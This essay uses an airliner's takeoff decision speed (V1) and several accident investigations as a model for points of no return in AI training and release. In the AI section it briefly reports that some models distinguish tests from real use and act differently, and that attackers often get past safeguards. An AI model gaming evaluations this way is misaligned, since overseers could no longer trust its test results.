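# Takeoff decision speed (V1) as a model for a point of no return in AI deployment

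## How V1 works, and what it is compared with in AI

V1 (pronounced "vee one") is a speed that an airliner's crew calculates before each takeoff, while the aircraft is parked, so that they have time to check it and don't have to work it out at 250 kilometres an hour. Up to V1, the crew can abandon the takeoff and still stop on the runway. Past V1, airlines train their pilots to continue even if an engine has just failed, because the remaining runway may be too short to stop on and the aircraft is fast enough to take off on the engines that still work.

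Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face choices that seem similar to a pilot's decision to continue or abandon a takeoff. They must decide whether to train a larger system and whether to release it, and some of these steps are hard or impossible to reverse. Developers could apply the idea of V1 by fixing the last safe stopping point in advance and acting on it when it comes. Whether AI has such a point depends on what goes into V1, which is a stricter idea than its popular name, "decision speed", suggests.

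### The takeoff roll

The aircraft starts from a standstill at one end of the runway and accelerates when the pilots set takeoff thrust. One pilot flies while the other watches the instruments and calls out speeds. During this part of the takeoff, the crew can still reject (or abort) it by braking hard, pulling the thrust levers back to idle and raising the speedbrakes, which are panels on the wings that add drag and press the wheels onto the runway. The *Takeoff Safety Training Aid* (1994), a training package from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, uses "rejected takeoff" only for a takeoff that the crew abandons after setting thrust and starting to roll, so turning back at the runway entrance doesn't count.

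The other pilot then calls "V1". If the pilot flying has not begun to stop by then, the takeoff continues unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly. At these speeds, even the time it takes to say "V1" matters. The FAA's *Takeoff Safety*, a guide for pilots, describes a large US airline whose crews must finish saying "V1" by the time the aircraft reaches that speed. James Albright, who has flown US Air Force 747s and Gulfstream business jets, commits to the takeoff when he hears the first syllable, "Vee".

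At the rotation speed, VR, the pilot raises the nose, and the aircraft lifts off a moment later. Under the FAA rule on takeoff speeds, VR cannot be lower than V1, so the last chance to stop always comes before the nose rises or at the same instant. A heavy jet near V1 covers 200 to 300 feet every second, by the FAA's figures, and gains 3 to 6 knots each second.

### Two definitions under one name

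*Abbreviations and symbols*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), currently defines V1 in two ways. It is the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop, such as applying the brakes, for the aircraft to halt within the distance calculated for stopping. It is also the lowest speed at which the pilot can continue the takeoff after losing the critical engine, the one whose failure would most impair the aircraft, and still reach a required height within the takeoff distance.

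The latest safe stop and the earliest safe continuation are separate quantities, which the FAA's training package calls maximum V1 and minimum V1, respectively. They need not be equal, because the first depends on the aircraft's brakes and the second on its thrust and lift.

Neither definition mentions a decision, and the omission is deliberate. *Improved Standards for Determining Rejected Takeoff and Landing Performance* (1998), the FAA rule that introduced the present wording, gives the history. Regulations of 1957 called V1 "the critical engine failure speed". An amendment that took effect in 1978 renamed it "takeoff decision speed", which pilots could read as either the speed at which to start deciding or the speed by which to have decided. In 1990 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, reviewed a series of overruns and asked the FAA to define the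 term clearly. The FAA first proposed adding "takeoff decision speed" to its list of definitions. One commenter objected that this would prolong the confusion, since V1 is really a "pilot action speed". The FAA agreed and deleted the term.

The objection is that a pilot must notice a problem, decide what to do and move a hand or foot, all before V1. A pilot who starts deciding at V1 will start braking at a higher speed. If the plane is at the greatest weight the runway allows, an overrun is then "virtually assured", according to the FAA's pilot guide.

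The old name, "decision speed", is still used although it was abolished. Lacagnina (2011), in *High Time to Redefine V1*, found it in recent publications by the FAA itself and by accident investigators in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He blamed the length of the official definition (72 words) and petitioned the FAA to adopt "takeoff action speed" instead. Two years later, the petition had received no comments. Airbus's safety magazine still labels V1 "decision speed", directly above a correct two-part definition.

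### The stopping distance and the going distance

Accelerate-stop distance is the runway an aircraft needs to accelerate to V1, begin stopping there and come to a halt. Under the FAA rule, the manufacturer calculates the distance for an aircraft that accelerates on all engines until one fails, then accelerates less strongly until the pilot reacts at V1, and then brakes to a stop. The manufacturer adds the distance the aircraft would cover in two seconds at V1. It repeats the calculation with all engines running throughout and publishes the longer distance. It must assume brakes worn to the permitted limit, and on a dry runway it can't count reverse thrust, although pilots would normally use it.

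Those two seconds exist because test pilots know they are about to stop and airline pilots do not. The extra runway allows for the longer time a surprised crew takes to work the brakes, thrust levers and speedbrakes, but pilots often mistake it for time to think. Around 2016, Albright sat in a training course where the instructor taught that V1 had a two-second reaction time built in. Albright then asked a younger pilot what he would do if several red warnings lit up at V1. The pilot said he would read them, and when asked whether he had time, he answered, "I have two seconds." For a Gulfstream V with a V1 of 130 knots, Albright puts the margin at 439 feet. Two more seconds of acceleration would add about ten knots of speed and some 500 feet to the stop, more than the whole margin, and the brakes would have to absorb about 15 percent more energy.

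Manufacturers, regulators and pilots also disagreed about the size of that margin. The 1978 amendment made manufacturers assume two further seconds of acceleration after V1, which lengthened the stopping distance. It applied only to designs submitted after it took effect, so older American types still in production could carry more passengers or cargo from the same runway than newer European ones, and a European manufacturer complained. In 1998 the FAA switched to two seconds at constant speed, which cut the runway needed by an estimated 150 feet on average. In exchange, it required manufacturers to allow for worn brakes (about 150 feet more with typical steel ones) and wet runways (about 220 feet more). The FAA judged the combined changes at least as safe as the old rule. Pilots and the Canadian and Dutch authorities opposed them unless they also applied to existing aircraft. Even V1 is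 therefore partly negotiated, though the dispute was over runway length, which anyone could measure.

Accelerate-go distance is the distance an aircraft needs to accelerate, lose an engine just before V1, continue the takeoff on the remaining engines and reach a required height. That height is 35 feet on a dry runway, but the FAA accepts 15 feet on a wet one, which permits a lower V1 and therefore fewer high-speed stops on a slippery surface.

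Raising V1 moves the two distances in opposite directions. As Airbus' *Getting to Grips with Aircraft Performance* explains, a higher V1 means a longer run-up and a longer stop. It also means that the aircraft has spent more of its run on full power before the engine fails, so it reaches flying speed sooner. Plot both distances against V1 and the curves cross. At the crossing they are equal, and the distance there is the balanced field length, in general the shortest runway from which the aircraft may take off at that weight. (There is a further requirement, a 15 percent margin on the ordinary takeoff with all engines working, which often sets the limit for four-engine aircraft.)

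### A worked takeoff

An illustration with round numbers, belonging to no real aircraft, shows how the pieces fit. Suppose that the aircraft:

- accelerates at 2 m/s² on all engines and at 0.8 m/s² after one fails;
- brakes at 3 m/s²;
- lifts off at 75 m/s (146 knots);
- needs 400 m more to climb to the required height.

Treat the engine as failing exactly at V1, which leaves out the second or so of reaction time before it. A body that accelerates steadily from rest at a rate a reaches speed V after V²/2a metres, and braking obeys the same formula. With V in metres per second, the two distances in metres are:

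Accelerate-stop = V²/4 + V²/6 + 2V

Accelerate-go = V²/4 + (75² − V²)/1.6 + 400

The stopping distance is the sum of the run-up, the braking and the two-second margin. The going distance is the sum of the run-up, the slower acceleration from V1 to lift-off, and the climb. The two are equal when V is about 69 m/s, or 134 knots. The aircraft then uses 1,193 m to reach V1. Stopping takes another 795 m of braking plus 138 m of margin, and going takes another 533 m on the ground plus 400 m of climb. Either way the total is about 2,130 m, which is the balanced field length.

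An aircraft has used more than half the runway by the time it reaches V1, and a heavy aircraft can use much more. Albright once asked a 747 flight engineer, who was sure that half the runway would be left at V1, to look outside when he called it. The runway was just over 10,000 feet long, and the marker the engineer saw showed 3,000 feet remaining.

Suppose that the pilot in the example brakes three seconds late, and all engines keep producing thrust until then. The aircraft has travelled another 216 m and is moving at 75 m/s, with 717 m of runway left. If the brakes reach full force immediately, so that the whole two-second margin is used for braking, the aircraft leaves the end of the runway at about 71 knots. If the crew needs those two seconds to get the brakes, thrust levers and speedbrakes into position, it leaves at about 92 knots.

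### When V1 does not exist

On a runway of exactly balanced length only one speed will do. Changing the length, with the same aircraft and the same weight, gives this:

| Runway | Latest safe stop | Earliest safe continuation | Possible V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 m | 140 knots | 128 knots | any speed from 128 to 140 knots |
| 2,130 m | 134 knots | 134 knots | 134 knots |
| 2,000 m | 130 knots | 139 knots | none |

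On the longest runway, planners can choose V1 from a range. Choosing one near the bottom, which the FAA calls a reduced V1, leaves more runway for a stop. Most airline takeoffs have some spare runway because the aircraft weighs less than the runway would allow. Crews rarely know how much, since few operators tell them, and the FAA's pilot guide advises them to treat V1 as a limit however much runway seems to remain.

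On the 2,000 m runway, an aircraft moving at between 130 and 139 knots is too fast to stop and too slow to continue safely on its remaining power. It passes through that range in a little over two seconds, and on nearly every flight nothing would go wrong in that time, but the takeoff is still illegal. The operator has to find a longer runway or make the aircraft lighter. Since the route mostly determines how much fuel is needed, making it lighter tends to mean carrying fewer passengers or less cargo. FAA officials openly acknowledged that this costs airlines revenue.

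So V1 exists only if the earliest safe continuation comes no later than the latest safe stop. A point of no return, the moment after which an action or its effects can no longer be undone, is a much weaker thing. The 2,000 m runway has one, at 130 knots, and the aircraft will cross it whether or not anyone has worked out where it is. What the short runway lacks is somewhere safe to go afterwards. V1 marks a change in which action is safer, and half of the evidence behind it concerns continuing. (Continuing is not irreversible either. A crew that loses an engine at V1 usually flies round and lands, with the whole runway in front of it.)

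"Safe" here means meeting the regulator's standard. US military standards, as the FAA described them in 1998, let an aircraft that has lost its critical engine lift off at the very end of the runway and clear obstacles with no margin. The lowest speed at which the same aircraft could safely continue its takeoff would therefore be lower under those rules than under the civil ones.

### What fixes V1

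V1 can be a single number because several things are known before the aircraft moves. One is the length of the runway, which surveyors have measured and which does not change during the takeoff. Operators are not allowed to plan a takeoff that needs more runway than there is.

Another is how the aircraft performs. Manufacturers establish this in flight tests that include at least six rejected takeoffs, with FAA pilots and engineers taking part, and one full-energy stop on brakes that have at most a tenth of their permitted wear left. They use the results to draw up charts, and the crew or its dispatchers look up V1 for the day's weight, flap setting, temperature and airport altitude. The FAA has deliberately kept that list of inputs short. When two commenters proposed calculating stopping distances from the actual state of the brakes on each flight, it refused, arguing that another variable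 would raise the chance of error. It also doubted that anyone could measure brake wear reliably enough, and preferred to assume the worst brakes on every takeoff. The remaining inputs can still be wrong. In 2009, the crew of Emirates flight 407 calculated its takeoff speeds from the wrong weight.

V1 is also calculated for a failure specified in advance, the total loss of power from the critical engine at a stated speed, and guarantees nothing about other situations. The FAA's training package notes that the reference conditions may leave out runway friction and failures other than an engine's. Pilots are therefore instructed to continue the takeoff after V1 unless the aircraft cannot fly. The crew of Ameristar flight 9363 rejected its takeoff after V1 in 2017 because the aircraft could not fly.

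Finally, the crew can see its speed continuously. The airspeed indicator shows the same quantity as the calculated V1, and the reading rises smoothly enough for a pilot to anticipate reaching it. Without such a reading, even a perfect calculation could be useless on the runway.

### V1 as a shipping date

People in software borrowed the idea of V1 well before the present wave of AI. Sober Build Engineer's 2012 blog post *Running the Pre-Release-Roll Numbers* is about release engineering, the work of getting finished software to users. It defines a product's V1 as the point in a project after which the release will ship regardless. Project managers, vice presidents or business stakeholders usually set this point, rather than release engineers, and often don't write it down. The post's advice is to find out where it lies and put it in the release checklist, along with which faults will stop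 a release and which will not. If a fault will not stop the release, the team ships anyway and sends out an update later. Under this approach, exceptions should be as rare as air disasters.

This is sensible advice for running a team, because a written rule cuts short tiring arguments about every late bug. But it keeps V1's rule of continuing past a set point and drops the reasons for it. An aircraft past V1 may not have enough runway left to stop. The software team could still stop, because the only obstacle is that its managers are unwilling to delay, and they could change their minds in an afternoon. Nor has anyone shown that shipping with the fault is safer than holding back. The post relies on the update to make shipping safer, which assumes that the team can still reach the product after release and that the fault will do no irreparable harm in the meantime.

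People inside an organisation can easily mistake a deadline of this sort for a safety limit, because the two feel the same to them. An AI company that has announced a launch, booked the computing power and told its investors may well have passed a V1 in the 2012 sense. Passing it reflects the company's own commitments and has no bearing on whether the system is safe to launch or whether the company could still cancel the launch.

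### What AI developers can stop, and when

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly run the model on examples and tasks, adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve the results. Scaling up means training with more computing power, more data or a larger model. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, and they find out what a model can do largely by trying it.

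A developer can halt a training run and keep the weights where they are, which is about the closest AI equivalent to a low-speed abort. This may be expensive, but nothing has been released yet. Once the model is in use, however, the first users are often the developer's own staff, who may have it write code or run experiments before outsiders know it exists. It can then do damage or speed up development of the next model before anyone makes what the public would recognise as a decision to deploy.

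Public release takes two main forms. Users reach a hosted model through its developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, add safeguards later and withdraw the model. Withdrawal ends further use on those servers but does not undo what users have already done with the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and alter them, including by training the safeguards away. The developer cannot recall the copies. Releasing an update later, as the software team can, does not help if someone prefers to keep the old version. The IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a February summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, identifies misuse of open-weight models as harder to prevent and trace.

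Hosting has its own weaknesses. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers layering safeguards over training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole system. Skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. The same update put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, while *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on when to publish weights, puts the gap at only a few months. A developer that keeps its weights private therefore delays the free release of models with similar abilities, but probably not for long.

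*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety rather than ideology or precedent. This is like finding the earliest point at which a takeoff can safely continue, since it requires evidence of safety before going ahead. Most discussion of points of no return in AI covers only the latest point at which stopping is safe. An equivalent of V1 would need both points, measured on the same scale.

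AI's closest equivalent to that scale is the capability evaluation, a test that estimates what a model can do, for example by counting how many of a set of hacking tasks it completes. Developers and governments use the results to set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards, or a halt, are required. An evaluation samples only some tasks on some days, so its score is an estimate of the model's ability, whereas a speed reading measures the aircraft's speed itself. The model can also affect its own score. According to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026), a press release for the 2026 safety report, some models can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each.

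## Ameristar flight 9363 and other aborts after V1

On 8 March 2017, the captain of Ameristar flight 9363 abandoned a takeoff from Ypsilanti, Michigan, about 12 seconds after V1. The aircraft, a Boeing MD-83 due to take the University of Michigan basketball team to Washington, ran off the end of the runway at about 100 knots. One of the 116 people on board had a minor injury, a cut leg. After an investigation of almost two years, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the captain had been right to stop.

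### The takeoff

The captain, who was flying, knew the older DC-9 well but was still learning its successor, the MD-83, so a check airman (an instructor pilot) sat beside him and was formally in command. According to NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2019), wind had cut the airport's power and forced the controllers to leave their tower. The crew calculated a V1 of 139 knots and a rotation speed of 142 knots. Because of the gusts, they agreed to wait until about 150 knots to raise the nose, a standard precaution against sudden wind changes near the ground. The captain also briefed the usual rule that they would continue the takeoff if an engine failed at or after V1.

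| Seconds after the "V1" call | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The check airman calls "V1" |
| 6 | He calls "rotate" at about 151 knots, and the captain pulls back on the control column |
| 10 | The captain asks what is going on |
| 13 | The captain calls "abort" and the brakes come on; the speed peaks at 173 knots |
| 15 | The spoilers (speedbrakes) deploy |
| 18–20 | The thrust reversers deploy |
| 21 | The aircraft leaves the pavement at about 100 knots |
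| 29 | It hits a raised road at about 40 knots and stops |

The check airman protested that one doesn't abort above V1 like that. The captain replied, "It wasn't flying." The aircraft crossed 950 feet of grass and went through the airport fence before stopping with its tail on the road. Everyone got out through the emergency exits, although one escape slide failed to inflate.

### Why the control check passed

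An aircraft raises its nose with its elevators, hinged panels at the back of the tailplane. On an MD-83, the control column moves the elevators indirectly, through smaller panels called control tabs on their trailing edges. At takeoff speed, air pressing on the tabs swings the elevators, but the air is too slow to do this while the aircraft is taxiing.

The check airman tested the controls on the way to the runway, as the manual required, by moving the column fully forward and back. This moved the tabs, which worked, and he felt nothing unusual. The test could not detect that the right elevator had jammed with its trailing edge down, which later stopped the nose from rising. Many AI tests also measure a substitute for the thing of interest. The captain could not have detected the jam on his walk around the aircraft either, because the elevators are some 30 feet above the ground, the broken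 linkage is invisible from below, and a working elevator on a parked MD-83 often hangs down too.

The flight data recorder had been registering the fault for more than two hours, but the crew had no way of seeing it. From the time they switched on the power, the left elevator moved in the wind while the right one stayed still.

The aircraft had been parked for two days downwind of a hangar a quarter of a mile long. Its elevators were designed to withstand a horizontal gust of 65 knots, and the strongest gust on record at the airport was 55. But the design rule let manufacturers treat the gust as a steady load. Boeing's simulation showed that the hangar broke the wind into turbulence, which pushed the elevators rapidly up and down and slammed them against their stops. When the NTSB applied steady loads to the aircraft's other elevator, the elevator did not jam even at the equivalent of a 75-knot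 gust. The investigators concluded that the slamming had forced the linkage past its normal travel, where it locked.

Boeing had known for years that the cockpit check could miss such a jam. In 1999 a similar aircraft aborted a takeoff at Munich with a jammed elevator after standing in gusts of up to 70 knots. Concern about the wind had prompted a test of the controls from the cockpit, which found nothing wrong. Boeing warned operators and revised the maintenance manual to have mechanics move the surfaces by hand after winds above 65 knots. At Ypsilanti the wind stayed below that figure, so nobody had to do it. Even if the wind had exceeded it, Ameristar might not have noticed, because it had assigned no one to monitor the wind around its parked aircraft.

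### Four seconds too late

The NTSB used the aircraft's actual deceleration to calculate the last point at which the captain could still have stopped. Braking had to begin by about 5,000 feet into the takeoff roll, but it began four seconds later, at about 5,800 feet. At the 5,000-foot point, the captain had been pulling on the column for only three seconds. The nose had also taken about three seconds to start rising on the crew's previous takeoff in the same aircraft, which was normal, so the captain had no sign yet that this takeoff was different.

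The airspeed at that point was about 164 knots, 25 knots above V1. As on most airline takeoffs, there was runway to spare, so the aircraft could still have stopped safely well after V1. But the last chance to do so passed before the crew had evidence of a problem, partly because they delayed the call to rotate as a precaution against gusts. At the recorded acceleration, the aircraft passed 142 knots about three and a half seconds before the check airman called "rotate", and this delay used up most of the time that the captain turned out to need. The NTSB nevertheless judged the precaution appropriate, given what the crew knew.

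With the elevator jammed, the aircraft could not safely continue the takeoff at its V1 of 139 knots or at any other speed. If the captain had kept the power on, it would still have reached the grass, but much faster. Ameristar's manual allowed a high-speed abort if there was serious doubt that the aircraft could fly, and Boeing's allowed one after V1 if the captain judged the aircraft incapable of flight. The NTSB called the decision to abort "both quick and appropriate".

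It also praised the check airman. When he heard "abort," he began to reach for the control column, saw that the captain had already pulled the power back, and helped with the braking instead. The investigators wrote that the result could have been catastrophic if he had taken over and tried to continue.

### The ground beyond the runway

The captain's decision made the overrun slower, and the condition of the ground past the runway made it survivable. A runway safety area is a cleared, level strip around a runway, which under the US standard extends 1,000 feet past each end. The Ypsilanti airport had brought this one up to standard between 2006 and 2009, as part of a $20 million project that filled in a ravine up to 30 feet deep, removed a taxiway and moved the fence and the road about 200 feet further out. In its press release *Undetectable Flight Control Malfunction Cause of Jetliner Runway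 Excursion* (2019), the NTSB says the safety area probably helped prevent serious injuries.

Getting such areas built took decades. The NTSB first asked for them at existing airports in 1977, after a DC-9 aborted a takeoff in Denver, ran into two ditches and caught fire. The FAA replied that this would be "impractical and infeasible". Twenty years later, the FAA found that 58 percent of safety areas met the standard and another 25 percent could be made to, at a cost of $1.2 billion. Because overruns were rare, it required the work only when an airport was already rebuilding a runway. Its national programme, begun in 1999, kept that condition. In November 2005 Congress required commercial airports to meet the standard by the end of 2015. The following month, a Boeing 737 landing in Chicago ran off a runway that had 82 feet of safety area, hit a car on the road outside and killed a child.

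Airports without room for 1,000 feet of grass can install an arrestor bed, a block of lightweight material that slows an aircraft by crushing under its wheels. The FAA developed these beds in the 1990s, after the NTSB asked it in 1984 to study the idea. They had stopped 13 aircraft by July 2018, and the latest count in FAA's *Engineered Material Arresting System (EMAS)* is 26 aircraft with 497 people aboard.

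A standard bed is designed to stop most aircraft that enter it at up to 70 knots, which leaves little room for a late abort. Ameristar's manual warned that, on a runway with no length to spare, an abort begun one second after V1 could send the aircraft off the end at 70 knots or more. Flight 9363 ran off the end at 100 knots. A bed would have slowed it, but beds are not designed to stop aircraft at that speed.

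### An abort that should not have happened

On the night of 19 September 2008, a Learjet 60 business jet overran the runway at Columbia, South Carolina, after its captain aborted above V1. The captain, the first officer and two of the four passengers died, and the other two passengers were seriously injured, according to NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (2010). (Code7700, an aviation website, lists six deaths.)

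According to NBAA (2010), the US business aviation association, nobody had checked the tyre pressure for about three weeks, and it had fallen to roughly 140 pounds per square inch against a recommended 219. The tyres burst during the takeoff roll. The captain, who had remarked in her briefing that they had plenty of runway, did not know what had happened and decided to stop.

By then, pieces of tyre had flown into the wheel wells. They damaged hydraulic lines and electronic sensors, so the engines pushed the aircraft forwards when the crew selected reverse thrust (Lacagnina, 2010, *Thrust into an Overrun*). The investigators found no evidence that the aircraft was uncontrollable, so aborting for an unknown problem went against the captain's training. They also found that the unwanted forward thrust made the accident worse by substantially raising the speed at which the aircraft left the runway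 (findings reprinted in *LJ60, Columbia SC USA, 2008*).

An accelerate-stop distance assumes that the stopping equipment works. Burst tyres can impair that equipment, but an aircraft that is already fast enough to fly barely needs its tyres to take off. The noise and shaking made stopping feel like the cautious choice to the crew, but stopping depended on the tyres that had just failed.

### When continuing fails too

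UPS flight 2976, a three-engine MD-11 freighter, took off from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025. The cockpit transcript in AvBrief's *NTSB Releases Video of UPS MD-11 Engine Separation* shows the V1 call at 17:12:58 and "rotate" four seconds later. A ringing noise began three seconds later, and a thump followed at 17:13:09. The left engine and the pylon that held it had torn away from the wing, and a fire had started where the engine had been.

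The aircraft rose about 30 feet, according to radio altimeter readings in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. It cleared the fence beyond the runway, struck a warehouse roof with its landing gear and crashed into the buildings behind it. The crash killed all three crew members and 11 people on the ground, and a twelfth died of injuries 51 days later.

An MD-11 that only loses power from one engine at V1 should be able to climb away on the other two. The preliminary data show the right engine speeding up after the separation, small disturbances in the tail engine, and a steady groundspeed of about 184 knots. It is still unknown why the aircraft did not climb, and NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* (January 2026) leaves that question to a performance study. NTSB's investigation page, *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026), lists no final report as of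 early December 2026. In July, Funk (2026) wrote in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* that the report might not appear until late 2026 or early 2027.

Investigators have traced the separation as far as a cracked bearing in the pylon's rear mount. Boeing had told operators in 2011 about four such failures on three aircraft and judged that they did not endanger flight. Officials from Boeing and the FAA have since acknowledged that they misunderstood the risk. In 1979, an American Airlines DC-10, the type the MD-11 was developed from, had also lost its left engine and pylon while rotating at Chicago. It climbed to about 325 feet, rolled over and crashed, killing 273 people.

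The crews at Ypsilanti and Louisville both discovered that something was badly wrong about ten seconds after the V1 call. The MD-83 was still on the ground and could be stopped, though it overran the runway, while the MD-11 was already lifting off. V1 allows only for an engine losing power, not for one tearing off the wing, although pilots may not be able to tell the two failures apart at first.

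### What 135 late aborts had in common

*Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), a study from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, is the most thorough survey of late aborts. It covers 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew of a commercial jet or turboprop began to abort after V1. In 90 percent of them, the aircraft did not stop on the runway.

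The true proportion among all late aborts could be far below 90 percent. The sample includes only cases that the authorities classed as accidents or serious incidents, and running off a runway is very likely to be classed as one. A crew that aborted five knots late on a long runway, stopped and taxied back would usually be missing, and nobody knows how many such aborts there were. The sample also leaves out crews who had the same trouble after V1, continued and landed safely, so it cannot show directly how much safer continuing is.

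Van Es also judged, with hindsight, whether each abort had been correct:

| | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Should have continued | 51% | 44% |
| Right to abort | 33% | 32% |
| Could not be determined | 16% | 24% |

Van Es split the cases at 1993 because the industry released its big training package on rejected takeoffs that year. The fall from 51 to 44 percent comes almost entirely from growth in the undetermined group. Among the cases he could judge, 60 percent of aborts were wrong in the first period and 58 percent in the second. The rate of these accidents and incidents per takeoff fell by about a quarter, but van Es could not attribute that to the training, because engines, tyres and maintenance had also improved and newer aircraft suppress minor warnings during takeoff.

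The wrong decisions were rarely careless. At Frankfurt, one captain felt a bang and the worst vibration he had ever known after V1, and concluded that the aircraft could not fly safely. A tyre had burst, and he was one of the few in the sample who managed to stop on the runway. Another captain at Frankfurt saw two buzzards hovering over the runway in front of his 747. When he heard a bang, he believed he had lost both left engines and aborted at 177 knots. One bird had gone into one engine, and he had to steer the aircraft onto soft ground to avoid hitting the landing-guidance equipment beyond the runway.

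Most of the aborts, 77 percent in the earlier period and 82 percent in the later, did not involve engine trouble. Van Es thinks this is because an engine failure is easier to judge. Crews have instruments that show it and a rule for what to do before and after V1. They often have neither for a bang, a shudder or an odd warning light, and in the simulator they mostly practise engine failures.

### Reaction times near V1

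In 17 percent of the earlier cases and 11 percent of the later ones, pilots decided before V1 to abort the takeoff but took the first action after V1.

A 1970 Qantas simulator experiment described by van Es shows how this happens. The pilots expected a normal takeoff, but an engine failed just before V1. In 86 percent of runs, somebody called out the failure within two seconds. After the call, the pilot took more than two seconds to react in 35 percent of runs and more than four in 17 percent. At an airliner's usual acceleration, a four-second delay adds 12 to 24 knots.

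Don Harris and a colleague at Cranfield University asked experienced airline pilots to abort takeoffs at various speeds in a simple 747 simulator. The pilots responded faster as the speed rose, but their average response slowed again close to V1, which was 141 knots. The experimenters timed the reaction to a call to abort, so diagnosing the fault cannot explain much of the delay. The pilots may have been weighing whether it was already too late to stop, though the experiment can't show what they were thinking.

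Real cases look similar. In five accidents for which van Es gives timings, crews took between 0.8 and 4 seconds to act after recognising a problem. Manufacturers' calculations allow one second before V1 to recognise an engine failure, plus the two-second margin after V1. The slower crews would have used up that allowance before the brakes took effect.

Boeing studied another source of delay, the division of tasks between the pilots. In a 1992 study in a 737 simulator, crews had the least runway left when the first officer both called the abort and carried it out. Boeing recommended that captains do both, and many airlines, including Ameristar, adopted this. The evidence was thin, because the first officer did both in only six trials and an experienced Boeing captain played the first officer. An airline later repeated the tests with a large group of its own crews, including real first officers,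 and the results made Boeing more confident in its advice.

### What the rule gains, and the exception it needs

A crew that hears a bang at 140 knots has a couple of seconds to decide what to do, with poor information and usually no experience of anything similar. Van Es estimates that crews reject about one takeoff in 1,800, nearly always at low speed, so a long-haul pilot may face one every 25 years. Fixing V1 beforehand moves most of the decision to a time when the crew can think. After the V1 call, each pilot knows what to do and what the other will do, without having to identify the fault. Roughly half of the crews in the NLR sample should have continued the takeoff instead of aborting.

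But about a third of those aborts were right. A rule with no exception would have required those crews, like the captain at Ypsilanti, to continue in aircraft that were not safe to fly. The rule needs an exception, but it is hard to decide how broad to make it. The FAA's guidance lets pilots abort after V1 if the aircraft is "unsafe or unable to fly", whereas Boeing's manual for the MD-83 refers only to an aircraft "incapable of flight". "Unsafe" leaves more room for error, since a burst tyre can feel extremely unsafe. Van Es found that pilots often have no guidance on what makes an aircraft unsafe to fly, so they judge by how bad the situation seems.

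The Ameristar captain had better evidence, because he had pulled the column back further than for a normal rotation, at well above the normal speed, and the nose had not moved. The captain at Columbia and the two at Frankfurt had no such evidence. An exception limited to direct signs that the aircraft will not fly, such as a failure to respond to the controls or the loss of several engines, would have covered the Ypsilanti abort and excluded the other three.

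A drawback of the narrow version is that the clearest of those signs appears only when the pilot tries to lift off, when it may be too late to stop on the runway. Crews who use it correctly will sometimes overrun, which is a strong reason to keep the ground beyond the runway clear. They also need practice. Van Es recommends training pilots on failures other than engine failures, including some unannounced ones in the simulator, and turning as many open-ended judgements as possible into "if this, then that" rules. Ameristar did not train its pilots on the MD-80 series, which includes the MD-83, to abort after V1.

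## Emirates flight 407 and speeds calculated from a wrong weight

Eight years before the Ypsilanti accident, in which the crew had a correct V1 but the aircraft could not fly, an Emirates crew at Melbourne had the wrong V1 for a sound aircraft. The first officer had typed one wrong digit into a laptop when entering the aircraft's weight, and none of the four pilots in the cockpit discovered the mistake until they were in the air. Their Airbus A340-541 left for Dubai on the night of 20 March 2009 with 275 people on board. It ran off the end of the runway at 157 knots and hit a light and several antennas before climbing away. Nobody was hurt.

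### One wrong digit

The aircraft weighed 361.9 tonnes, according to *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report. The crew added a tonne for last-minute changes, so the first officer meant to enter 362.9 into the laptop that calculates takeoff figures, but he entered 262.9. The investigators thought he had most likely hit the 2 key instead of the 3 next to it.

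The laptop then worked correctly and returned figures for a much lighter aircraft. The ATSB later ran the calculation with both weights:

| | For 262.9 tonnes (used) | For 362.9 tonnes (intended) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 143 knots | 149 knots |
| Rotation speed | 145 knots | 161 knots |
| Flap setting | 1+F | 3 (more flap, more lift) |
| Assumed air temperature | 74 °C | 43 °C |
| Green dot speed | 225 knots | 265 knots |

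Most takeoffs don't need full power, so crews reduce thrust to limit engine wear. On an Airbus they do this by entering an assumed air temperature higher than the real one, and the engine computers limit the thrust to what the engines could deliver in air that hot. With 74 °C entered, the engines produced far less thrust than the aircraft needed.

The green dot speed is the most efficient flying speed with flaps and wheels up. It depends only on weight and altitude, so it is a good test of whether someone has entered the wrong weight.

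### How the error got past the checks

Emirates had five checks that should have caught a wrong takeoff weight. The captain first checked the laptop entries silently, while the first officer was on the radio to air traffic control and someone else in the cockpit was chatting. The two pilots should then have compared aloud the weight on the laptop with the correct weight in the aircraft's flight computer, but they skipped this step. They should also have compared the weights silently a little later. The voice recording can't show whether they did, but neither noticed the difference.

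During the next check, the first officer read 361.9 from the flight computer. He had copied 262.9 from the laptop onto the paper flight plan, but he read it out as "326.9", corrected himself to 362.9, and added a tail to the first 2 to make it a 3. He believed he had only miscopied the number.

Finally, he read out the green dot speed of 265 knots from the flight computer. The laptop's figure was 225, and the two were supposed to agree within 2 knots. The captain hesitated, then said "yes". Both numbers begin with a 2 and end with a 5, and the ATSB suggested that the captain was looking at the last digit, where he expected any difference to be.

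The first officer had the same habit. The weight errors he had seen came from the one-tonne allowance or small changes in fuel, so he focused on the right-hand digits. He noticed that 74 °C looked high and meant to check it, but other tasks distracted him. One of the two relief pilots normally checked the takeoff calculation himself, but that night people standing in the cockpit blocked his way to the second laptop. The crew were not in a hurry, and the aircraft left the gate seven minutes early.

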